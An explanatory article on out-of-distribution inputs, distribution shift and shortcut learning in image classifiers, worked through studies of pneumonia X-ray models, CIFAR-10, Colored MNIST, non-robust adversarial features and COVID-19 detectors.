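# What looks unfamiliar to people and what is out-of-distribution for a model

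## What does it mean for an input to be unfamiliar to a person or to a model?

A machine-learning model, such as a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, learns from examples. It tends to work well on inputs that resemble those examples and less well on others, which researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD). People who use a model can rarely inspect the examples, so they judge inputs by appearance. An ordinary-looking X-ray seems safe to give the model and an unrecognisable picture does not, but either judgement can be wrong.

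Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, then tested it on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. The network would probably misclassify an unremarkable frontal X-ray of an Indiana outpatient without pneumonia. It flagged 77% of the pneumonia-free Indiana X-rays, compared with 29% of those from its two training institutions combined. The researchers set the threshold for flagging separately for each group of X-rays so that the network caught at least 95% of real cases, which produces many false alarms. The contrast is partly misleading, because the network also flagged 77% of the pneumonia-free X-rays from the NIH alone. The combined rate is probably lower because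 pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai data, so a network that can tell the two hospitals apart can clear most NIH patients regardless of what their lungs look like.

The opposite case comes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and airplane. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) took a network trained on these photographs and blanked out 95% of the pixels in each test picture, keeping those that most affected the network's answer. To a person, the remaining pixels look like a meaningless scatter of dots. Four people who tried to name the objects in such pictures were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The network was right 94.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as on whole photographs.

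### Training distribution and distribution shift

Write x for an input, such as an X-ray, and y for its correct label, such as "pneumonia". The training distribution is the population of examples, with their frequencies, that supplied the model's training data. In that population p_train(x) stands for how common the input x is, and p_train(y|x) for how often the label y goes with it. The population that the model meets in service has its own p_use(x) and p_use(y|x). (For images p(x) is strictly a density, since hardly any exact image occurs twice.)

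Developers usually split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the test data are then independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each example is drawn separately from the same population as the training data. A good score on i.i.d. test data is evidence only about new examples from that population. The score can't show whether the model learned the rule the developers wanted or a shortcut, which works only while the test data resemble the training data.

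Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data in use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, sets out the common types:

- Covariate shift: p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same.
- Label shift: p(y), the frequency of each label, changes while p(x|y), the look of each class, stays the same.
- Concept shift: p(y|x) itself changes, so that the same input now calls for a different label.

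*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night, which is a covariate shift. Anyone can see the difference between day and night, but a street at night is still familiar to people.

Real cases are seldom this simple. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking that the supposedly stable part is stable. The difference between the hospitals, for example, could easily be mistaken for label shift alone, because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's. Most Mount Sinai images were bedside scans of patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so a typical pneumonia image may well have looked different there. Mount Sinai also counted an X-ray as positive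 if the radiologist had explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites, so the same image could have been labeled differently elsewhere.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is absent from the training distribution or very rare in it, and a collection of inputs is OOD when it comes from a different distribution. But researchers who build OOD detectors, software that scores how unlike the training data an input is, mostly use the term for an input from a class that the training data lacked, as the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish four kinds of OOD data and warn that the ambiguity may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

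### Strange, rare and wrong

An input may look strange to a person, be rare under the training distribution, or cause the model to err, and these are three separate properties. How strange it looks depends on the viewer, while its rarity depends on the training data and is the same for every model that learned from them. Whether a model errs on the input depends on the particular model. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and notes that a second network with a different design or different learned weights will probably have a different scope.

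A model is not necessarily wrong about inputs that are rare in its training data. In another experiment, Zech and colleagues built a training set in which pneumonia was equally common at Mount Sinai and the NIH, so recognising the hospital no longer helped. They measured the result by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network scored 0.739 on fresh X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana, which it had not been trained on. The Indiana data held only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to rule out a moderate loss, but there is no sign of one. But a model must be wrong when the correct answer is not one of its options. For example, a model that can only answer "cat" or "dog" will misclassify any frog, however ordinary.

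An error also doesn't imply that the input was rare. A network trained only on NIH X-rays and tested on new NIH patients had an AUC of 0.750 and wrongly flagged 75% of the patients without pneumonia. Their X-rays look ordinary and came from the training distribution by construction, so the errors arose because the task was hard and the network was mediocre at it.

An input can look strange to a person whether or not it lies outside a model's training distribution. Images made up of scattered pixels look meaningless to people, but Carter and colleagues trained networks from scratch on only such images, and the best network classified 95.0% of new ones correctly. The images are in-distribution for those networks and out-of-distribution for a network trained on whole photographs.

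| | Covered by the training data | Not covered by the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary to people** | A new NIH chest X-ray, for a network trained on NIH X-rays | An Indiana chest X-ray, for a network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays |
| **Strange to people** | A scatter of CIFAR-10 pixels, for a network trained on such scatters | The same scatter, for a network trained on whole photographs |

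In these examples, the top left cell is the dangerous one and the bottom right cell is the safe one, the reverse of what one would expect. The NIH network raises a false alarm for three out of four patients without pneumonia, while the photograph network names nearly every scatter correctly. These examples don't support a broad conclusion, though. The scatters were an easy test for the photograph network because Carter and colleagues used that same network to choose the pixels. Other networks trained on the same photographs, including one of identical design, classified only 26% to 29% of the scatters correctly. Some inputs in the bottom right cell also have no correct answer, such as white noise shown to a model trained on natural images, an example given by Geirhos and colleagues.

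The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs is also less sharp than a table makes it look. Guérin and colleagues tested a network on CIFAR-10 test images at increasing brightness. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the originals and fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. There is no clear step at which the images stop being in-distribution, and even at the last one the network labels more than a third of them correctly. They even argue that only the training examples themselves are unambiguously in-distribution. In a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, even ordinary test images fall outside the region that the training examples enclose.

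They do offer a precise criterion, which is to call a set of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it drops below a threshold that the user picks. But this makes OOD a property of a set and of one model. It also makes OOD another name for error, so nobody could then ask whether rare inputs cause errors. It seems better to treat rarity as a matter of degree and measure accuracy separately.

### When only the frequencies change

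Under correlation shift, some feature goes with the same label less often than it did in training. Each input could still have occurred in training, so the image itself contains nothing new, whereas in the earlier examples it might have.

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with Colored MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in red or green. The link between colour and label is reversed between training and testing. In a small version with invented numbers, there are 200 images in training and 200 in use, and the model has to classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9).

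| Image | Number in training | Number in use |
|---|---|---|
| Low digit, red | 90 | 10 |
| Low digit, green | 10 | 90 |
| High digit, red | 10 | 90 |
| High digit, green | 90 | 10 |

A model with the rule "red means low" gets 180 of the 200 training images right, but only 20 of the 200 images it sees in use. A model that uses the shape of the digit does equally well on both sets.

A green 3 from the right-hand column is of a kind that was uncommon in training but not new, because the training data included ten green low digits. Counting colours and digits separately would not expose the change, because both columns hold 100 red and 100 green images, and 100 low and 100 high digits. The change shows only in a tally of which colour goes with which digit, over many images. Green low digits are nine times as common in use as in training, so a single green 3 is weak evidence for someone who already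 suspects this exact shift, but it cannot reveal the shift to anyone else.

Ye and colleagues turn this into a measure that runs from 0 to 1. For each feature value that occurs in both populations, they add up how much the probability of each label differs between training and use, and weight the sum by how common the value is in the two populations. They then add the weighted sums and halve the total. Among red images, the share of low digits falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the share of high digits rises from 0.1 to 0.9, a total difference of 1.6. The difference for green images is also 1.6. Each colour has a weight of 0.5, so the correlation shift is ½ × (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.8. Ye and colleagues use a second measure, diversity shift, for feature values that occur in only one of the populations. It is zero here, but it would rise above zero if blue digits appeared in use, and a single blue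 digit would be enough to detect the shift.

The example also shows that one shift can fit more than one of the earlier names. A green 3 is still a 3, so p(y|x) has not changed for the image as a whole, and the shift counts as a covariate shift. But the link between colour alone and the label has reversed, so a model that relies on colour fails just as it would under a concept shift. Which description matters in practice depends on the features the model learned to use, and these are not visible in the data.

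A population can shift even when each new value is typical of the training data. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, use an example to separate outliers from OOD data. The training data are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In use, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is some small number ε. If ε is 0.1, practically every number in use falls between −0.3 and 0.3, where the training data are densest, so none of them is an outlier. Yet only about 24% of training values fall in that range, so a few dozen values drawn from the training distribution would be very unlikely to all fall there. A check that scores each number by its density under the training distribution would miss this shift, because it rates the shifted numbers as more typical than the training data. Their average log density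 is about −0.92, compared with −1.42 for the training data.

It is also easy to mistake a strange-looking input for a sign that the distribution has shifted. If one X-ray in 10,000 looks bizarre, a training set of a million contains about a hundred bizarre X-rays, so when a radiologist sees another, it is very weak evidence that the population of X-rays has changed.

### Why "OOD for a person" has no settled meaning

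Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that calling an input, such as the scattered pixels, "OOD for people" has no clear meaning. A model's training set is finite, and its developers control what goes in. A person learns from a lifetime of varied experience that nobody recorded, so not even an approximate p_train(x) is available. That experience also differs from person to person (a radiologist and a patient find different X-rays odd) and keeps growing, whereas a model's training set is complete when training stops.

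Xu and colleagues approximate unfamiliarity with a score based on how far human accuracy falls on distorted images. This score measures difficulty, which is only part of what people mean by unfamiliar. A pencil sketch of a cat looks very different from a photograph of one, but almost anyone can recognize the cat.

The definition has also become harder to apply to models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that large general-purpose models learn in stages, first from a huge general collection of data, then from pairs of instructions and responses, and then from data such as people's preferences between answers. One input can be familiar to one stage and OOD for another. Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format, which the general collection may cover and the instruction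 data may not. If the model then fails, it lacks practice in following that kind of instruction, and more knowledge about code would not help.

Developers often keep a model's general collection of training data secret or document only part of it. Unlike a person, such a model has a training distribution, but outsiders cannot consult it. To judge whether a question is rare for a commercial language model, they often have little evidence except how ordinary the question looks.

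## Why do models rely on features that people ignore?

An input looks ordinary to a person when the features that the person uses are all present. A model can still fail on that input if it learned to use some other feature and that feature has changed. For example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use the object's location instead of its shape. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when location no longer predicted the label.

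Most people would sort these pictures by shape, but sorting by location works just as well on the training pictures. So does counting white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars. Nothing in the training pictures indicates which of the three rules the researchers intended, and adding a million more pictures with the same arrangement would not have helped.

### Four kinds of decision rule

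A decision rule is any way of getting from an input to an answer. Geirhos and colleagues sort the possible rules by how far they keep working:

- Some rules fail even on the training data. "Call it a star if there is a white pixel" is one, because every picture has white pixels.
- Overfitting rules are right on the training data and wrong on new examples from the same distribution. A rule that memorised each training picture would do this.
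- Shortcuts also work on new examples from the same distribution, but they fail when conditions change. Location and pixel counting are both shortcuts.
- The intended solution, which here is shape, keeps working when the object moves or changes size.

Testing on i.i.d. data cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution, so the test data have to differ from the training data in some way. Each change exposes only some shortcuts. For example, if object size were randomised, a network that counts pixels would fail, but one that uses location would still pass.

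### Correlations in the data

A model can learn a shortcut only if some feature tends to appear with the label in the training data. The standard example is grass in photographs of cows. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow on a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one photograph of a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For another, the closest label was "mammal".

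Three hand-picked photographs are weak evidence, but Beery and colleagues also measured the effect with camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. They trained a network on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. When tested on the same species, it misclassified 19% of the animals at those locations and 41% at new locations in the same region. Background is probably only part of the reason. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal, the errors fell to 8% and 20%, so the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. The locations also differed in lighting and type of camera, and cropping does not remove those differences.

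Cows graze, so a correlation like the one between cows and grass reflects the world rather than a mistake in data collection. Geirhos and colleagues therefore expect larger datasets to contain shortcuts too. It helps to have data in which the feature and the label don't occur together, such as many images of cows on beaches.

### Training favours any feature that works

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The standard loss depends only on the answers, not on which features produced them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. Once a network has learned one feature that predicts the answers well, learning a second does little to reduce the loss. According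 to Geirhos and colleagues, the most common loss for classification tends to make networks stop learning when they have found a simple predictor.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses "predictivity" to mean how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data. Suppose half of a hospital's scans come from patients with a disease, and a marker in the corner agrees with the label in 95% of the scans. The intended feature, a visible sign of the disease, agrees in 90%. At a new site, the marker appears at random and so agrees with the label only half the time, while the sign of disease still agrees in 90% of scans.

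| What the model follows | Accuracy at the training site | Accuracy at the new site |
|---|---|---|
| The marker | 95% | 50% |
| The intended feature | 90% | 90% |
| The best combination of both | 95% | 50% |

The last row may be surprising. If the two features err independently, a model that weighs them perfectly for the training site still follows the marker whenever they disagree, because the marker is right in 68% of those cases. What the model has learned about the disease therefore affects only its confidence, and its answers are the same as those of a model that uses the marker alone. At the new site, the features disagree on half of the scans, and the model is right on only 10% of those.

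A developer who tests at the training site sees 95% accuracy with the marker and 90% with the intended feature, and picks the marker. That is the better choice until more than one in nine future scans come from the new site, when the marker's overall accuracy falls below 90% (0.95 − 0.45 × 1/9 = 0.90).

### Easy features can beat better ones

In this example the marker was the better predictor, but networks sometimes rely on the worse one, so predictivity cannot fully explain which features they use. Hermann and colleagues call the other factor availability, meaning how easily a model can extract a feature from the input.

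To separate the two, they built artificial data in which each example contains two numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. The sign of each number indicates the label, and the core feature is right 90% of the time. They then spread both numbers over 100 input values and multiplied the shortcut's contribution. This adds no information, so a statistically optimal classifier would give the same answers. But when the shortcut was right only 85% of the time and was scaled up 64 times as much as the core feature, networks relied on the shortcut far more than the optimal classifier does. The bias grew with the number of layers and was nearly absent in linear models, which can only add up weighted inputs.

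In images, a feature can be more available simply because it is larger. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, and made the circle larger. A standard image network, ResNet-18, relied too heavily on the circle even when the square was the better predictor. This may explain the reliance on grass, because a background usually covers more pixels than the animal in front of it. They tested the idea on Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds shown on water or land backgrounds. The network relied on the background more than the background's predictivity justified. When they shrank the background or removed its colour, the network did better on water birds shown on land and land birds shown on water.

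Two papers describe other forms of availability. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks first learn the features that vary most in the raw data. In a set of red and green digits, colour alone accounted for 25% of the variation between images. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studies images whose useful information is mostly in fine texture. Networks learned from a few low-frequency components (broad changes in brightness or colour), even though the fine detail predicted the label better. They did learn from the fine detail when the broad components were no longer there to compete with it.

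### A theory of why shortcuts win

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, offer a mathematical account based on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. The kernel can be split into patterns called eigenfunctions, and they treat each one as a feature. Each feature has an eigenvalue λ, and the larger it is, the faster the network learns the feature. After training for a time t at learning rate η, the fraction of a feature still to be learned is e^(−ηλt). When only 5% of one feature remains to be learned, 74% of a feature with a tenth of the eigenvalue remains.

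They then assume that the data fall into clusters, such as a large one of water birds on water and a small one of water birds on land. Patterns tied to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so if 95% of the images fit the shortcut, the network learns the shortcut first.

A head start would not matter if the other features caught up, but in this theory they don't. For a linear network, and clusters whose centres lie at right angles to each other, the final weight of a cluster's feature has the size

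w = πm / (s + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero and s is the average variance within clusters. Take m = 1 and s = 1. A cluster with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.32 and one with 2.5% gets 0.024, about thirteen times less. If s is 0, both weights are 1. So the common cluster dominates only because images within a cluster differ from each other.

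Hermann and colleagues proved that linear networks have no bias towards available features, but their proof assumes very little variance within each class. Lim and colleagues argue that real data vary more within each class, and that a linear network can then be biased too. They also challenge an earlier explanation, that models rely on shortcuts because training tends to push examples as far as possible from the boundary between classes. In their analysis, models still prefer shortcuts when that tendency is penalized.

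The proofs cover only linear networks and idealised clusters. Lim and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on photographs of celebrity faces, and found that the shortcut labels were more available than the true ones. However, they identified the shortcut labels from the trained network's predictions, which made this result more likely.

Neither account says much about the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule's total cost is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, plus the extra bits it needs per example because its predictions are imperfect, times the number of examples N. With invented numbers:

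| Rule | Bits to describe it | Extra bits per image | Cheapest when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut | 100 | 0.5 | below 2,500 |
| Intended feature | 1,100 | 0.1 | 2,500 to 90,000 |
| Recognise the site and apply its local pattern | 10,100 | 0 | above 90,000 |

More data helps at first, because the simple shortcut's errors add up until they outweigh the advantage of its simplicity. Still more data hurts, because the better fit from a complicated rule that works only at the training sites starts to outweigh its added complexity. Marty and colleagues tested this on images of digits, with colour as a simple shortcut and a small watermark specific to each image source. Across their experiments, the dataset sizes at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes, though the networks switched gradually. The theory assumes that each rule uses entirely separate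 features, which is rarely true of real images.

There may be no middle range in which the intended feature is preferred. In the earlier example, the hospital marker predicts better than the sign of disease and is presumably simpler too. If so, no amount of data from the same site would make the sign of disease the preferred feature.

### Features that people see but disregard

People can see the grass behind a cow and the metal token that hospital staff place on an X-ray, but they disregard both because they know that neither makes something a cow or a case of pneumonia. Someone who suspects that a model relies on such a feature can look for it in the training images.

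Large general-purpose models have these shortcuts too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects 124 cases, from a pool of 55,911 questions, in which a visible cue misleads models that answer questions about images. For example, a model might say the weather is rainy because someone is holding an umbrella, although the sun is shining. Fifteen models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 30 to 50 percentage points lower on generated images with such cues than on ordinary questions. This gap doesn't show how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers started from questions that GPT-4o had got wrong and kept a cue only if it lowered the score of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

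Further training on images with misleading cues reduced one small model's reliance on shortcuts. The model then got 78% of the original questions right for kinds of cue it had not seen, up from 35%. But its performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14%, which suggests that the shortcuts had been helping there.

### Features that people cannot perceive

Other features are too fine or too faint for people to notice, even if they look through the training images. The evidence for them comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a model misclassify them, but so slightly that people see no difference. Ilyas and colleagues argued that the alterations change real features of the image that help to classify ordinary pictures. Before that, researchers had mostly regarded adversarial examples as malfunctions.

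Their definitions are for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average over all images is zero.

- A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so that its sign tends to match the label.
- A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive even after an adversary has made the most damaging small change to each image.
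- A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust.

The definition of a non-robust feature does not depend on whether people can see the feature. But a change too small for people to notice can reverse a non-robust feature, so people evidently do not rely on it.

To test whether such features predict anything, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. They took each picture in an existing training set, picked another class at random, and altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified the picture as that class. They then gave the picture that label. For example, a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

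The new network learned something useful, which suggests that the alterations were meaningful. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10% right, it got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it got 87.9%, compared with 96.6%.

One possible flaw is that the alterations add faint traces of a visible cat. Another researcher, Gabriel Goh, found that such traces could explain a small part of the accuracy. The results of a second version of the experiment are harder to explain this way. It gave every class a fixed wrong label, such as "cat" for all dogs. A network that learned from the visible animal would call every real dog a cat and score close to zero. The network in the experiment scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet, so it must have relied largely on something other than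 the visible animal.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept that non-robust features work for networks trained on labels but doubt that they capture much about the images. They trained networks in ways that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture, and then measured how well a simple classifier could use what the networks had learned. With contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same picture, robust features from a set of small photographs reached 78% of the score from normal images, while non-robust features reached 7%. With ordinary training on labels, non-robust features reached 65%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. The results suggest that these features, although they predict labels, carry little other information about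 what is in the picture.

Non-robust features are also common in medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the mislabelling experiment on five medical collections in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. They measured balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally. Networks that could learn only from non-robust features scored 59% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

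They then did the reverse with adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images and so discourages it from using non-robust features. The table gives balanced accuracy on clean images and on images damaged by noise, blur, compression and similar effects.

| | Clean, normal training | Clean, adversarial training | Damaged, normal training | Damaged, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
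| **Tissue slides** | 89% | 76% | 25% | 46% |
| **Retinal scans** | 83% | 73% | 28% | 61% |

Non-robust features improved accuracy on images like the training data and lowered it on damaged ones. The exception was the chest X-rays, where adversarial training did not give the best result on damaged images. The images were only 32 pixels wide and the damage was artificial, so Mouton and colleagues have not shown that the same trade-off holds when a model trained at one hospital is used at another.

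### When an ignored feature is real signal

None of this proves that a model should use the features people use. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine the aim may be to do better than people, and a model that uses only the features doctors use may miss what they miss. A rule based on a feature that nobody intended the model to use is a shortcut only if the feature stops predicting the label somewhere the model is used.

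Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Call a thing "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald seen so far supports "all emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "all emeralds are green", yet nobody expects blue emeralds. The observations cannot justify the preference for green, just as the training pictures of stars and moons cannot justify the preference for shape. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave people a sense of which things are alike, which helped their ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this is a reason to trust familiar features but does not show that unfamiliar ones are unreliable. For example, networks that predict how proteins fold may owe some of their success to patterns that people cannot grasp.

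However, a feature can predict well and still be an artefact. Buckner's example is a lens flare, which is a reliable sign of a bright light near the edge of the picture. The lens produces the flare, and another lens may produce a different one, so a model that relies on flares may fail when the camera changes.

There is also a practical argument for using features that people can recognise, even if they make the model less accurate. A doctor who knows that a model relies on cloudy patches in the lungs can notice when a scan is too blurred to show them, but could not notice the loss of a pattern that people cannot see. Mouton and colleagues would keep non-robust features where accuracy on familiar data is the only goal, and avoid them where the images are likely to change and safety matters most.

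That choice would be easier if developers could tell which imperceptible features are real and which are artefacts. Buckner argues that the field lacks a theory for telling them apart, and that the standard checks on held-out data cannot replace one.

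## What have medical imaging models used in place of signs of disease?

Medical images carry traces of the hospital, the machine and any treatment the patient has had. These traces can predict disease because patients differ between hospitals and machines, and because doctors treat the people they have diagnosed. Researchers have repeatedly found that models trained to detect a disease respond to these traces in images that look ordinary to a radiologist.

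### A pneumonia model that used the hospital

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana. The network they trained on NIH and Mount Sinai data had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The results for each hospital suggest a reason. The AUC was 0.805 on the new Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the new NIH X-rays alone, both far below the 0.931 for the same X-rays combined. Combining the two sets adds comparisons between patients at different hospitals, and the network did very well on those. Pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai that recognising the hospital is enough to get most of these comparisons right.

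Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai, over 99.9% in both cases. They also tested a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one. The rule had an AUC of 0.861, higher than the pneumonia network achieved within either hospital.

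The number of X-rays of each kind explains the rule's score:

| | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| **Mount Sinai** | 14,515 | 27,881 |
| **NIH** | 1,353 | 110,767 |
| **Share from Mount Sinai** | 91.5% | 20.1% |
| **Share from the NIH** | 8.5% | 79.9% |

The AUC is the probability that the rule ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. The rule ranks them correctly if the one with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, which has a probability of 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731. If both are from the same hospital, which has a probability of 0.915 × 0.201 + 0.085 × 0.799 = 0.252, the ranking is random and is right half the time. The AUC is therefore 0.731 + ½ × 0.252 = 0.857. The published figure of 0.861 differs slightly because it comes from the test set, which holds only a fifth of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients.

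By the same arithmetic, if the network had ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, and ordered the X-rays within each hospital as well as it actually did, its AUC would have been 0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 = 0.929, where 0.184 and 0.068 are the shares of pairs that come entirely from Mount Sinai and entirely from the NIH. The actual AUC was 0.931. This doesn't prove that the network ranked the X-rays this way, but it shows that the network could score about this high on the combined data without detecting pneumonia any better than it did within each hospital.

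It also changes what the drop to 0.815 at Indiana means. That figure is about the same as Mount Sinai's alone and higher than the NIH's alone. The network seems to have been about as good at detecting pneumonia in Indiana as elsewhere, and 0.931 was a misleading measure of that ability.

### What happens when the hospitals differ more

A shortcut can also make a model worse at its task. Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital differed. The balanced set, in the middle row, is the one described earlier.

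| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at the NIH | AUC on the two hospitals | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on new patients from the same hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. The size of the loss is uncertain because Indiana had so few cases. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 0.552 to 0.730 for the top row and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced set.

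### Which marks reveal the hospital

Zech and colleagues did not show that the pneumonia network used the metal token in the corner of the X-ray, which marks the patient's left or right side. The heatmap that highlights the token comes from the network trained to name the hospital. Some retellings are too narrow because they credit the token. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) is similarly narrow in summarising the study as showing that models can detect pneumonia from differences in text on the images.

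Zech and colleagues also found that the network did not need the token to identify the hospital. They divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions and measured how strongly each region indicated the NIH. On average, about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that the network may have used subtle differences in how the hospitals take, process or compress their images. These would be acquisition traces, which are marks left on an image by a camera, scanner, compression or resizing, often too faint for people to see. But the study could not establish which marks the network used. The count of regions is also imperfect evidence that the token was unnecessary, because a deep network's value for one region also depends on pixels outside it, possibly including the token.

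In a later experiment, described in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) took 100,000 X-rays from each of four public collections, three American and one Spanish, and converted them all to the same size and file format. They then cropped each image to the lungs and covered the top two corners with black patches. A network still identified the right collection about 99% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did almost as well when everything except the heart and lungs was blacked out.

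Dack and Dai reduced the images to thin white outlines of the organs, and the network was still right about 89% of the time. Outlines contain no scanner noise, so faint traces in the pixels cannot fully explain this result. The patients may have differed in build or in how they stood, or the software that drew the outlines may have worked differently on each collection.

Using a model only at the hospital that trained it does not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. Pneumonia prevalence was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. Zech and colleagues later learned that the wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's files had inverted colours, with air in white.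 The inversion is easy to see, but the researchers noticed it only when they went through the images by hand.

### COVID-19 detectors trained on two sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained detectors on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another. A model could therefore get every training label right by using any consistent difference between the collections, whereas at Mount Sinai and the NIH the hospital was an imperfect guide to the diagnosis.

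DeGrave and colleagues recreated this approach, using 408 positive X-rays that others had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. They then carried out external validation, which means testing a model on data from places that supplied none of its training data. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

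Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on new images from the same sources and poorly on the other dataset. The Spanish data were supposed to be a better training set too, since the positive and negative images came from the same region and the same research team published them. But the negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, in a different period.

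Simpler networks had the same problem, so the size of the model did not explain it. DeGrave and colleagues also considered whether the two datasets defined COVID-19 differently. Images from publications probably show clear signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. The gap remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

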